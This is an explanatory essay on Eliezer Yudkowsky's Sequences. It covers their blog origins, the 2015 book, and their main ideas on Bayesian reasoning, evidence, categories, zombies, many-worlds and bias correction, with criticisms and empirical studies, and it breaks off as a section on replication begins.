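# Yudkowsky's Sequences: what the essays teach and how they shaped the rationalist community

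## How the essays were written, arranged and made into a book

The Sequences are several hundred essays on how to reason, which the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong between 2006 and 2009. They cover probability, psychology, evolution, language, physics and ethics. Most share the claim that human thinking goes wrong in regular ways, which a person can learn to notice and partly correct. Yudkowsky sorted many of the posts into ordered series, each on one theme, which gave the Sequences their name. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that he founded in 2000 to study the theory of smarter-than-human AI, published an edited selection as the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The people and groups that formed around LessWrong and related blogs make up today's rationalist community.

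### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Yudkowsky came to the subject through AI. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, he first tried without success to get people on SL4, a transhumanist mailing list, to use Bayes' theorem. He then went quiet to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, hoping to build a self-sustaining culture that would supply new researchers. His own statement of purpose is broader. In the preface to *Rationality* (2015), he describes a way of thinking that schools do not teach and that people pick up, if at all, from Richard Feynman's memoirs or an unusually good teacher. The two accounts are compatible, because he was writing for people who might take on large, hard problems (a choice he later listed among his mistakes), and AI was the problem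 he had in mind.

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Yudkowsky posted from the first month; the community's rerun notice *[SEQ RERUN] …What's a bias, again?* dates that essay to 27 November 2006. He blogged daily from August 2007 to May 2009, according to *Overcoming Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a page on his website that he later updated. He adopted the schedule as an experiment because he suspected that he would write faster if he made himself publish every day.

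LessWrong grew out of this blog. It went public in the last week of February 2009, and its members could write posts from 5 March. A page called "About Less Wrong" in the LessWrong archive is dated 23 February. On 27 February Yudkowsky announced, in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong*, that a beta version was live, where visitors could register and comment but only administrators could post. A second notice, *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, opened posting to anyone whose comments had earned 20 upvotes, a step that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to 5 March. These two stages explain why sources disagree on when the site began. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives February 2009, while the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites an anniversary post by the blogger Scott Alexander, "Five years and one week of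 Less Wrong", dated 13 March 2014, which would put the start at about 6 March. The date of 1 February, which also circulates, is too early.

The beta contained none of the old essays. Yudkowsky moved them over afterwards as what he called seed content, and their old addresses forwarded to the new ones. He had held back one last series, on building communities of rationalists, for the new site. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

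### The original arrangement

Yudkowsky published the essays daily for nearly two years, without a book outline. He built each argument on earlier posts and linked back to them. On his website he called the material "heavily interdependent", advised reading it in chronological order, and posted a graph of which posts depended on which.

About half of the essays ended up in named sequences, according to an index of the old arrangement at the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical AI research. Four of these counted as "core":

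- *Map and Territory*, on what beliefs and evidence are.
- *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, on explanations that explain nothing.
- *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, much the largest, with sub-series on politics, group enthusiasm, rationalization and self-deception.
- *Reductionism*, on how everyday things relate to the physics underneath them.

Yudkowsky also wrote *A Human's Guide to Words*, on definitions and categories, and series on evolution, quantum physics, metaethics, "fun theory" (what a good future would be like to live in) and his own intellectual history. The index also separates "major" from "minor" sequences, but only by size. Some essays belonged to two series. "Lonely Dissent", for instance, was part of both the series on group enthusiasm and the one on seeing things afresh.

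Readers complained that the essays had no default reading order. Rob Bensinger, who edited the book at MIRI, wrote in his release post, *Rationality* (2015), that their structure resembled "a complicated, looping web" more than a line.

### The 2015 book

Bensinger's remedy was to put the essays into 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, and the sequences into six parts.

| Part | Sequences | Subject |
|---|---|---|
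| I. Map and Territory | A–D | Belief, evidence and explanation |
| II. How to Actually Change Your Mind | E–K | Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, self-deception, group pressure |
| III. The Machine in the Ghost | L–N | Evolution, minds as goal-directed systems, words and concepts |
| IV. Mere Reality | O–T | Physical law, reductionism, consciousness, quantum mechanics, the limits of scientific method |
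| V. Mere Goodness | U–W | What makes things valuable, and how far to trust moral intuition |
| VI. Becoming Stronger | X–Z | Yudkowsky's own errors, hard problems, groups that practise rationality |

The book's first two parts are named after two sequences from the old core. Of the other core sequences, *Mysterious Answers* became sequence D, and *Reductionism* was spread across part IV. *A Human's Guide to Words* was kept as sequence N.

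Sources differ on the number of essays because they count different things. The book has 333 posts from the two blogs, 58 of which had never belonged to a named sequence. Bensinger added five older pieces from Yudkowsky's website, written between 2003 and 2008, which makes 338. Bensinger also wrote six introductions and Yudkowsky wrote a preface, which brings the total to 345, so "about 340" is a fair round figure for the whole book.

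The essays cut were mostly about physics and the far future. The book includes only 13 of the 40 essays that the old index lists under basic quantum mechanics, many worlds and timeless physics, and three of the roughly 25 essays on fun theory. Bensinger changed little of the wording, though one early reader complained that he had toned down some of the livelier examples. Alex Vermeer managed the project, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen checked the whole text for consistency, and dozens of volunteers proofread.

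The book is about 600,000 words long, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. MIRI let buyers name their own price, including nothing. In the comments on the release post, a reader who had meant to buy copies for other people concluded that they would get little from it, because it opened with balls in urns, used terms like "probability distribution" without explaining them, and kept returning to religion as its example of error. Bensinger accepted the first two points but replied that the stance on religion was so thoroughly part of the essays that removing it would take an entirely new book. This affects any later claim about how the Sequences change their readers, because the text puts many people off before it could influence them.

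Bensinger had planned a six-volume print edition. The first two volumes, *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, were printed, according to the online edition of Yudkowsky's *Rationality*. There is also an audiobook of the whole collection. For people who don't want to read all 333 essays, LessWrong offers a much shorter selection, the *Sequences Highlights*. Readers have also made their own versions, including a book-length summary called *Rationality: Abridged*.

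### Maps, biases and Bayes' theorem

The first part is named after the distinction between map and territory, on which the rest depends. The map is what a person believes, and the territory is the world those beliefs describe. Someone who is sure that a collapsed bridge is open has a wrong map, and their confidence doesn't make the bridge usable. The distinction is hardly controversial, but Yudkowsky is interested in the many ways people lose track of it, for example by treating their own puzzlement as a property of the thing that puzzles them.

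A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgment, not a random one. In *Biases*, the book's general introduction, Bensinger explains the difference with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten balls and guesses the proportions from them will often be off, but not in any particular direction, and a larger sample helps. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, every handful from the top has too many reds, and drawing more may not help at all. In a cognitive bias, the reasoner's judgment is skewed in this way. Yudkowsky's 2006 essay had defined biases by their cause, as obstacles to truth that come from the mind's own machinery. By that definition, a mistake that comes only from a lack of information is not a bias.

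Most of the examples come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one of their experiments, people thought a strong tennis player was more likely to lose the first set and then win the match than to lose the first set. That cannot be right, because every player who loses the first set and then wins the match has lost the first set. Another error, base rate neglect, is judging by how well a description fits while ignoring how common each possibility is. When told that Steve is shy, most people guess that he is a librarian rather than a salesperson, although salespeople in the United States outnumber librarians seventy-five to one.

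Yudkowsky's second main source was the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability theory as an extension of logic, with rules for how strongly to believe something on incomplete information. The essay title "Mind Projection Fallacy" is Jaynes's phrase. When Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, he joked about both sources. He wrote that as a boy he had dug up a silver amulet inscribed with Bayes's theorem, and that night he dreamed of a woman in white holding *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the 1982 collection that Kahneman and Tversky edited with Paul Slovic.

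Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, and shows exactly what people get wrong when they neglect base rates. Yudkowsky taught it through a medical problem in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, one of the five older pieces in the book. One percent of women aged forty who go for routine screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who do not. If a woman gets a positive result, how likely is she to have cancer?

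Most doctors, he reports, answer between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% of them get it right. Counting women makes the answer easy to see. Take 10,000 of them:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

The woman is one of the 1,030 with a positive result, and 80 of those have cancer. Her chance is 80/1,030, or 7.8%. The test is fairly good, but there are so many more healthy women that false positives far outnumber true ones. The doctors who answer 80% have confused how often women with cancer test positive with how often women who test positive have cancer. Wording makes a large difference. When researchers gave doctors the problem in counts much like these, 46% solved it.

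The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior is the probability before the test, 1%, which as odds is 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 80% divided by 9.6%, or about 8.33. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid +)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid +)}=\frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{healthy})}\times\frac{P(+\mid\text{cancer})}{P(+\mid\text{healthy})}=\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.80}{0.096}\approx\frac{8.33}{99}$$

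Odds of 8.33 to 99 equal a probability of 8.33/107.33, which is 7.8% again. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 90.4%, about 0.22, which lowers the woman's chance of cancer from 1% to roughly 0.2%.

This form makes it clear that evidence adjusts a person's earlier belief rather than replacing it. Yudkowsky writes that evidence "slides" the probability up or down, so the result depends on the starting point. He imagines a world in which one woman in a million has breast cancer, and a test catches 8 cases in 10 but wrongly flags 1 healthy woman in 10. A positive result multiplies a woman's odds of having cancer by eight, but her chance of having it is still only about 1 in 125,000 (he rounds it to 1 in 100,000).

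The likelihood ratio doesn't measure how many cancers a test misses. A test that catches 8% of cancers and wrongly flags 0.96% of healthy women has the same ratio as the mammogram, so a positive result is equally strong evidence of cancer, but the test misses 92% of cancers.

Yudkowsky answers the question of where priors come from first with jokes (scientists settle theirs by annual vote) and then seriously. He says a prior is right or wrong like any other belief, and one can check it against the world. For the mammogram problem, three studies would supply the three numbers. Most of the questions that the Sequences go on to discuss, from political disputes to the interpretation of quantum mechanics, have no survey of 10,000 cases to draw on, so their starting probabilities have to come from a less reliable source.

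## The theory of belief: evidence, explanation, words and reduction

Bayes' theorem can only adjust a belief that makes some observations more likely than others. Yudkowsky therefore starts with the conditions a belief must meet before evidence can bear on it.

### What a belief has to predict

In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (July 2007), Yudkowsky tests a belief by asking what it leads its holder to expect. In his example, two people argue over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One says yes because the air vibrates, and the other says no because nobody hears anything. If they left a recorder by the tree and attached an EEG to any brain they liked, both would expect the same readings, so they don't disagree about what happens in the forest.

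Yudkowsky calls a belief with no such consequences "floating". A student can learn that a novelist is "retropositional" and that retropositional authors show "alienated resublimation", and pass the quiz without learning anything about the novels. He suggests asking what a belief rules out, and treating it as floating if it rules out nothing.

This is close to logical positivism, the view from the 1920s and 1930s that a factual statement is meaningless if no observation could bear on it. But Yudkowsky doesn't go that far, because atoms exist even though people infer them without seeing them. To predict that a bowling ball dropped from a roof will land five seconds later, one needs to believe that the building is about 120 metres tall and that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared.

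Neither belief predicts the crash alone, though, so the slogan about rent is too simple. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we test statements against experience as a group, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is false. If he was right, a belief can be legitimate without making any predictions of its own, as long as it belongs to a set of beliefs that together make some.

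A reader's comment, *But why do beliefs need to pay rent in anticipated experiences?*, objects that a belief can also be useful for the comfort or social acceptance it brings. Yudkowsky's answer, in an essay on doublethink, is that nobody can tell whether a comforting falsehood does more good than harm without first finding out the truth, and by then it is too late to be fooled. This argument works against choosing a false belief on purpose, but less well for someone who grew up with a useful one and never questioned whether to keep it.

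### Evidence has to be able to go the other way

An observation supports a belief if its likelihood ratio is above 1, and counts against the belief if it is below 1. Yudkowsky adds a causal condition in the essay "What Is Evidence?". Light bounces off a shoelace into a person's eye, so what they believe about the shoelace depends on whether it is tied. If they would have believed the same thing either way, they learned nothing by looking.

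From this follows the rule he named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Before looking, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior:

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \lnot E)\,P(\lnot E)$$

Suppose Anna is 90% sure that a colleague is at work (H), and thinks there is an 80% chance she will see the colleague's car outside (E). Seeing it would raise her confidence to 95%. How confident should she be if the car isn't there?

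$$0.9=0.95\times 0.8+P(H\mid\lnot E)\times 0.2,\qquad P(H\mid\lnot E)=\frac{0.9-0.76}{0.2}=0.7$$

Seeing the car would raise Anna's confidence by 5 percentage points, and not seeing it would lower her confidence by 20. She is four times as likely to see the car as not, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 4 points.

Suppose she says that seeing the car would raise her confidence to 95%, and that not seeing it would raise her confidence to 92%, because her colleague cycles on busy days. No weighted average of 95% and 92% equals her current 90%. If she believes both statements, she should already be more than 92% confident before she looks out of the window.

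People do reason like this, sometimes with terrible results. Yudkowsky's main example is the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. A bad life was taken as proof that the accused was guilty. So was a good life, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign. To be consistent, he would have had to count sabotage as evidence against a threat.

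The rule is easy to over-apply. In the comments on *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reader pointed out that the theory of global warming predicts higher temperatures in Europe unless warming diverts the Gulf Stream, in which case it predicts lower ones. So either a rise or a fall could support the theory, depending on what the current did. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that the extra details are observable and specified in advance. Another reader noted that the rule fixes only the average of someone's possible later beliefs. Someone who is 50% sure that a ball is under a cup knows that lifting the cup will make them either 0% or 100% sure.

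The mathematics is old, and Yudkowsky told his commenters that he had coined the phrase but had not discovered the law. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists its other names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky's contribution was to use the law as a check that people can run on their own arguments.

### Explanations that explain nothing

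An explanation can fail the same test while feeling like an answer. In "Fake Explanations", a physics instructor shows students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool, and the far side is warm. The students suggest air currents or an odd kind of metal, but the instructor had turned the plate around before they came in. "Heat conduction" would be no better an answer if the student would have given it just as readily had the near side been warm.

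His historical example is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*, he says the theory made no advance predictions because people fitted it to each fire afterwards. This is unfair to the chemists. Joseph Priestley took "inflammable air" (hydrogen) for phlogiston, predicted that it would turn a metal's ash-like calx back into the metal, and found that it did. The theory also ran into trouble because metals gain weight when they burn, which would not have been a problem if the theory had allowed every possible result. The criticism better fits the late defenders who saved phlogiston by giving it negative weight.

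"Emergence" is his modern example. People say that intelligence emerges from neurons, and Yudkowsky suggests crossing the word out, or replacing it with "magically arises", to see whether the sentence loses any information. Usually it doesn't. He doesn't object to saying that one thing arises from another if the writer goes on to describe how. Some philosophers give the word more content than he allows. Mark Bedau calls a pattern weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the underlying rules is to simulate them step by step. Calling a pattern weakly emergent does rule something out, because finding a shortcut would refute it.

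### Words and categories

*A Human's Guide to Words* applies the test to definitions. Yudkowsky imagines reaching into a sealed barrel and pulling out eleven blue eggs and eight red cubes. When he next feels something egg-shaped, he expects it to be blue. If he calls the blue eggs "bleggs", he may think "blegg" as soon as he feels the shape and not notice that he has guessed the colour. A category is therefore a hidden inference from features a person has observed to features they haven't.

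In a later essay, factory workers sort blue eggs, called "bleggs", from red cubes, called "rubes". Bleggs are also furry and contain vanadium, while rubes are smooth and contain palladium. Then a purple egg comes down the belt. Yudkowsky says that whether it is really a blegg depends on why anyone is asking. If the factory wants vanadium, the workers need to know whether the egg contains any, and settling the definition of "blegg" won't help.

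He also explains why the question seems to stay open after someone has measured everything. For an object with five features, a brain could link every feature directly to every other, which takes ten links, or link each feature to a central "blegg" unit, which takes only five. In the second design, the central unit can remain unsettled even when all five features are known, and the person feels this as one more unknown fact about the object. The question of whether Pluto is a planet feels the same way, though astronomers on both sides knew its orbit and size.

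His remedy is to "taboo" the word, after the party game, and have both sides say what they mean without it. In the forest example, one person says that the tree makes vibrations and the other says that nobody has an auditory experience, so they no longer disagree. This works when the parties only wanted to describe something. Whether a fetus is a "person" is harder, because the word also carries legal and moral consequences, and people would still dispute those whatever words they used.

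Much of this predates Yudkowsky. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things people call "games" share no single defining feature, and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in experiments that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. The network diagrams come from earlier work on neural networks, and Yudkowsky's contribution was to use them to explain why an empty dispute feels substantive.

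### Asking why a question feels meaningful

The essays on reductionism turn that explanation into a general method. Their main claim is that people use maps with many levels, while the territory has only one. An engineer may think about wings and an airline about flights, but physics doesn't need a separate law for wings beyond the laws for their particles.

When a question resists every answer, Yudkowsky proposes asking a different one. Instead of "Do we have free will?", he asks what happens in a mind to make it feel as if there is such a question. His answer is that a brain choosing an action has to list several options before it knows which it will pick. Each option counts as possible at that stage, in the sense that the brain would carry it out if it chose it. To the person choosing, this feels like an open future. Physics may still determine the outcome, but it does so through the brain's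 process of choosing.

This is a form of compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true, which most philosophers already held. Daniel Dennett had spent decades explaining why people believe what they do about their own minds without assuming that those beliefs are correct. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he hadn't read much Dennett, but that Dennett seemed to be attempting the same sort of thing.

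The method is incomplete, because explaining why people ask a question doesn't show that it has no answer. A psychologist could fully explain why children wonder whether the moon is hollow, and the question would still have an answer. To dissolve a question, one also has to show that nothing is left to find out, and in the debate over consciousness the other side holds that something is.

### The reply to Chalmers on zombies

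A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person and behaves identically, but has no conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* reports that many people think zombies are conceivable and some think they are possible. If they are possible, the physical facts don't determine who is conscious, and physicalism is false. David Chalmers argued this at length in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

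In his 2008 reply, Yudkowsky considers what the zombies would write. Zombie Chalmers types the same books about the mystery of experience as the real one, with the same physical causes behind every keystroke. Yudkowsky argues that if zombies are possible, experience plays no part in why the real Chalmers writes his books, and they could be true only by an enormous coincidence. A theory that needs such a coincidence starts with a very low prior. He also points out that failing to notice a contradiction in the idea of a zombie is weak evidence that there is none, because contradictions can be very hard to find.

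Chalmers replied in the comments, in a passage the 2023 critique reproduces. He said the argument attacks epiphenomenalism, the thesis that consciousness has no effects, whereas he was defending only the possibility of zombies. Someone who accepts that possibility can also be an interactionist, who thinks consciousness affects matter, or a Russellian monist, who thinks experience is part of matter's inner nature, which physics does not describe.

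To show how interactionism fits, the critique uses the example of Casper, an undetectable spirit who occasionally makes a planet vanish by wishing it gone. A world without Casper could lose the same planets on the same dates, and the two worlds would match physically. Yudkowsky had replied to Chalmers that a world like that leaves out some of the causes, so its zombies would write about consciousness for no reason. He could add that the world without Casper needs a new law to remove the planets, so if the laws of physics count as physical facts, the two worlds are not physically identical.

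The critique goes too far in saying that no publishing philosopher could make the mistake of conflating the two theses. *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, an article in a philosophy journal, quotes Chalmers declining the label "epiphenomenalist" in 1996 and argues that his reasoning commits him to the view anyway. Still, Yudkowsky's argument needs another premise, which most physicists would grant, that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. With it, he can make a strong case against interactionists, but not against monists, who say that experience was already among the physical causes. In *Repairing Yudkowsky's anti-zombie argument*, a reader who shares his conclusion also says that the argument fails to establish it.

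Yudkowsky wrote that a substantial fraction of philosophers of consciousness, perhaps a majority, accepted that zombies were possible. In a 2020 survey of philosophers from all fields, 24% said zombies were possible, 37% said they were conceivable but not possible, and 16% said they were inconceivable. Many philosophers therefore agree with him that zombies are impossible, but far fewer think the debate should be over.

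### The case for many worlds

In quantum mechanics, a wavefunction describes every state a particle might be found in, and the Schrödinger equation governs how it changes. Each measurement shows only one result. Collapse theories explain this by adding a rule that measurement destroys the rest of the wavefunction. The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, does without this rule. The measuring device and the observer become part of the wavefunction, and each result happens in its own branch.

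Yudkowsky argues that this makes many-worlds the simpler theory. He uses Occam's razor to penalise long laws, not large universes, and many-worlds is the collapse theory with one law removed. That law is also strange, because collapse would be the only fundamental process that is random and faster than light. He concludes that many-worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence", and uses the case to argue that Bayesian reasoning can settle questions that experiments leave open.

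Since both theories predict the same measurements, the dispute looks like the one about the tree. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a spaceship that flies so far away that the expansion of the universe puts it permanently out of contact. Hardly anyone would say that the spaceship then ceases to exist, because that would require an extra law. The other branches likewise follow from laws that people accept for other reasons. I think this is a good answer, but it makes the first test much weaker, since a belief can now pass because of the predictions of the theory it belongs to.

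Physicists have mostly not been persuaded. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025) reports a *Nature* survey with more than 1,100 responses, mainly from physicists. In it, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach; 17% favoured "epistemic" views, on which the theory describes only what people know; and 15% favoured many-worlds. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct.

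A poll can't settle a question in physics, and several researchers told the magazine that Copenhagen's supporters had not thought it through. But the answers do show a weakness in the argument. Only 36% took the wavefunction to be real, while 47% called it a useful tool. For the second group, collapse is a change in a calculation, not a physical event, so removing a law from their own theory would not give them many-worlds.

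Many-worlds also has an unsolved problem with the Born rule, which experiments confirm. The rule gives each result a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, the number that the wavefunction assigns to it. If every result happens, it is unclear what those probabilities are probabilities of. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't explain the rule. If many-worlds turns out to need an extra law for it, the theory loses part of its advantage in simplicity. Yudkowsky made a reasonable case for preferring many-worlds, but not for treating the question as settled.

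### Objections to the Bayesian foundation

Critics accept Bayes’ theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls "a mathematical triviality", but they dispute whether it is enough for a whole theory of belief. They ask first where the priors come from. Yudkowsky's general answer is Solomonoff induction, which ranks hypotheses by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the data, with each extra bit halving the prior. "A witch did it" is short in English, but it gets a very low prior because a program that simulates a witch would be enormous.

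The length depends on the programming language, however, and no computer can carry out the full calculation. Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, which is true in the mammogram example. Yudkowsky is most confident about zombies and many-worlds, but the reply doesn't help there, because the rival theories predict the same data and the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

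Another dispute is over why degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. When a reader asked this under *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, others answered that it was mathematically proven, and one cited Cox's theorem. The physicist Richard Cox showed in 1946 that if plausibility is a single number, and different ways of reasoning to the same conclusion must give the same number, then plausibility can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability. Jaynes built his book on this result.

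The first condition assumes a lot, since a person may have only a vague range for the chance of a war in 2090, not a single number. The proof also has a technical gap. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite set of propositions that met Cox's conditions, as usually stated, but broke the rules of probability. The standard repair assumes an unlimited supply of propositions, which fits poorly with Yudkowsky's remark in the same comments that he is an "infinite set atheist". Defenders can fairly answer that the rules have to work for every possible problem, not just one small set, but that is another assumption.

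Other theorems reach a similar conclusion by looking at how people make decisions. *The Bayesian Mindset* summarises them as showing that people either act as if they were maximising expected value or make choices that are inconsistent or otherwise unappealing. Yudkowsky appealed to this kind of result when he offered a sceptical commenter some "Dutch Book" trades, which are bets that together guarantee a loss for whoever accepts them.

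Cox's theorem also covers beliefs at one moment, but Yudkowsky needs a rule for changing them. He told the same commenter that a person's P(H|E) today should be their belief in H tomorrow if they see E in between. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a puzzle about this rule. A traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountain path and knows they took it. If they had come by sea, the gate would have replaced their memories with false ones of the mountains. Once inside, they can no longer rule out the sea route, so their confidence that they came by the mountains should fall, although they have learned nothing new. They could have predicted this fall, so conservation of expected evidence fails. The problem is limited because it depends on a person being unable to trust their memory, but real people sometimes can't.

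The last difficulty is computing power. Covering every combination of 30 yes-or-no propositions takes more than a billion probabilities, and even with shortcuts, exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general. The introduction to one sequence in *Rationality* concedes that the best answer is often infeasible to compute. Yudkowsky treats Bayes as a standard rather than a procedure, much as thermodynamics limits every engine without specifying how to build one. On this view, a rule of thumb works to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian result.

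That is a sound defence of the theory, but it gives people little guidance in choosing between rules of thumb. They can't calculate the result the rules are supposed to approximate, so they have to try the rules and see which ones give accurate answers. In "When (Not) To Use Probabilities", Yudkowsky himself advises against turning a gut feeling into a number when no numerical method lies behind it.

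## The program for correcting bias, and tests of whether it works

Most of Yudkowsky's advice on changing one's mind consists of habits to use when one can't calculate an answer. Most of these habits are meant to counter motivated reasoning, which is searching for or weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. Psychologists have tested some of the findings behind this advice, and LessWrong has used surveys to test some of its readers.

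### Four habits

The skill of noticing confusion comes from an early essay, "Your Strength as a Rationalist" (2007). A man in a chatroom told Yudkowsky that a friend had called an ambulance for chest pains, and that the paramedics had said it was nothing and left. The story puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that paramedics always take the caller to hospital, but he explained it away by deciding that the friend must be obviously healthy. The friend had made it up. Yudkowsky concluded that he should have treated his puzzlement as evidence that either the story or his own beliefs were wrong. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 53% of those who answered said they were very comfortable with this skill, and 6% said they were not at all comfortable. These are self-ratings, though, and people who miss their own confusion can't know how often they miss it.

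Yudkowsky has said that if he could convey only one concept, it would be the one in *The Bottom Line* (September 2007). In the essay, one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever arguer to promote it. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes first and then writes down a probability. The inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so the arguer's conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of where the diamond is.

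The same applies to arguments people have with themselves. A driver whose brakes squeal may look for reasons not to repair the car. If the driver is really following the rule "never repair anything expensive", their safety depends on that rule, however good the reasons sound.

The signs the arguer lists may still be true, and a listener can learn from them by allowing for how the arguer chose them. Suppose there are ten signs and the arguer mentions three. If the arguer would have mentioned any sign that favoured box B, the other seven probably favour box A or neither.

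A reader objected in *Against the Bottom Line* that people don't think in this order. They reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasons to support it, and then check the reasons. On this account, bias enters when they check, because they stop early if they like the conclusion. This seems a better description of how people think, and it fits Yudkowsky's own test. A doctor's first impression of a patient depends on the patient, so it is evidence even though it came before the reasons. What matters is whether the doctor would change the diagnosis if the tests went against it.

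When a conclusion is too frightening to check fairly, Yudkowsky recommends leaving a line of retreat. *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat* dates his essay on this to 25 February 2008. Someone who may lose their job would first work out how long their savings would last and what other jobs are available, and only then estimate the chance of being laid off. The exercise is only meant to make the bad answer bearable enough to consider. A commenter complained that imagining a different world is no argument that it exists, which is true, but the exercise isn't meant to be one.

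*Crisis of Faith* (October 2008) describes the most demanding procedure. Yudkowsky recommends it for a belief that someone has long held, has spent money or reputation on, and treats as part of their personality, especially if they know a stock reply to every objection. These warning signs do not disprove a belief, and he says they apply to Richard Dawkins's belief in evolution as much as to the Pope's Catholicism. He advises resting the day before, setting aside several uninterrupted hours, and looking for the objections that hurt most rather than those the person can already answer.

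Yudkowsky's standard for effort is what it would take a believer to give up a religion. His example is Robert Aumann, an Orthodox Jew and Nobel laureate who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoning. Yudkowsky assumes that Aumann's crisis should end in atheism, which fits poorly with his requirement that a real crisis could go either way. By conservation of expected evidence, someone who already knows how a crisis will change their beliefs should change them now.

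It is unclear how many people have ever used Yudkowsky's "crisis of faith" technique. In April 2009, in *That Crisis thing seems pretty useful*, he offered it as an answer to readers who doubted that advanced rationality had practical uses. A commenter predicted that most people who read about the technique would never use it, and asked for examples. The comments include one second-hand report of a person who used it to change his mind about something important, with practical results.

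### When knowing about biases makes things worse

Yudkowsky saw early that teaching people about biases could backfire. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (April 2007), he describes telling his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply the same doubt to herself, but she was delighted and said she would use it all the time.

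Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument a "Fully General Counterargument", because it can be used against any conclusion, true or false. One acquaintance learned about overconfidence and used the idea to dismiss the experts, then made an elaborate forecast of his own. When Yudkowsky told him that clever people are good at defending bad beliefs, he began accusing Yudkowsky of being a clever arguer. After that, Yudkowsky tried never to teach overconfidence without first explaining how people apply such lessons selectively.

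His evidence came from the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. In their 2006 experiments, people spent more effort attacking arguments they disliked, and their views became more extreme after they read a balanced set of arguments. Both tendencies were stronger in those who knew more about politics.

Later work supports only part of this. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found that people generally moved towards the evidence they were shown, whichever side they started on. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2021 that people who reason well give more weight to what they already believe about the facts, which doesn't necessarily mean they are defending their party. A Bayesian should also distrust a report that contradicts a well-supported belief, so knowledge can make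 people harder to persuade without making them less rational.

There is better evidence that people see bias more readily in others. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) asked 653 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average respondent showed each of 14 biases. They rated themselves 4.20 on average and others 4.73, and the gap appeared for every bias.

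The cause is less certain. Participants had just read that people in general show each bias, so they may have rated the average person as biased only because the experimenters had told them so. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the others they tested. They also describe a 2012 study by Richard West and colleagues, in which more sophisticated thinkers claimed to be less biased than other people by a wider margin, but were generally no less biased on the actual tasks. A later study did not find this pattern. Still, there is little evidence here that intelligence protects people from the problem Yudkowsky warns about.

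### Which of the experiments held up

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences before psychologists began repeating one another's experiments on a large scale. Many well-known findings have since failed to replicate, but the ones he relied on most have held up fairly well.

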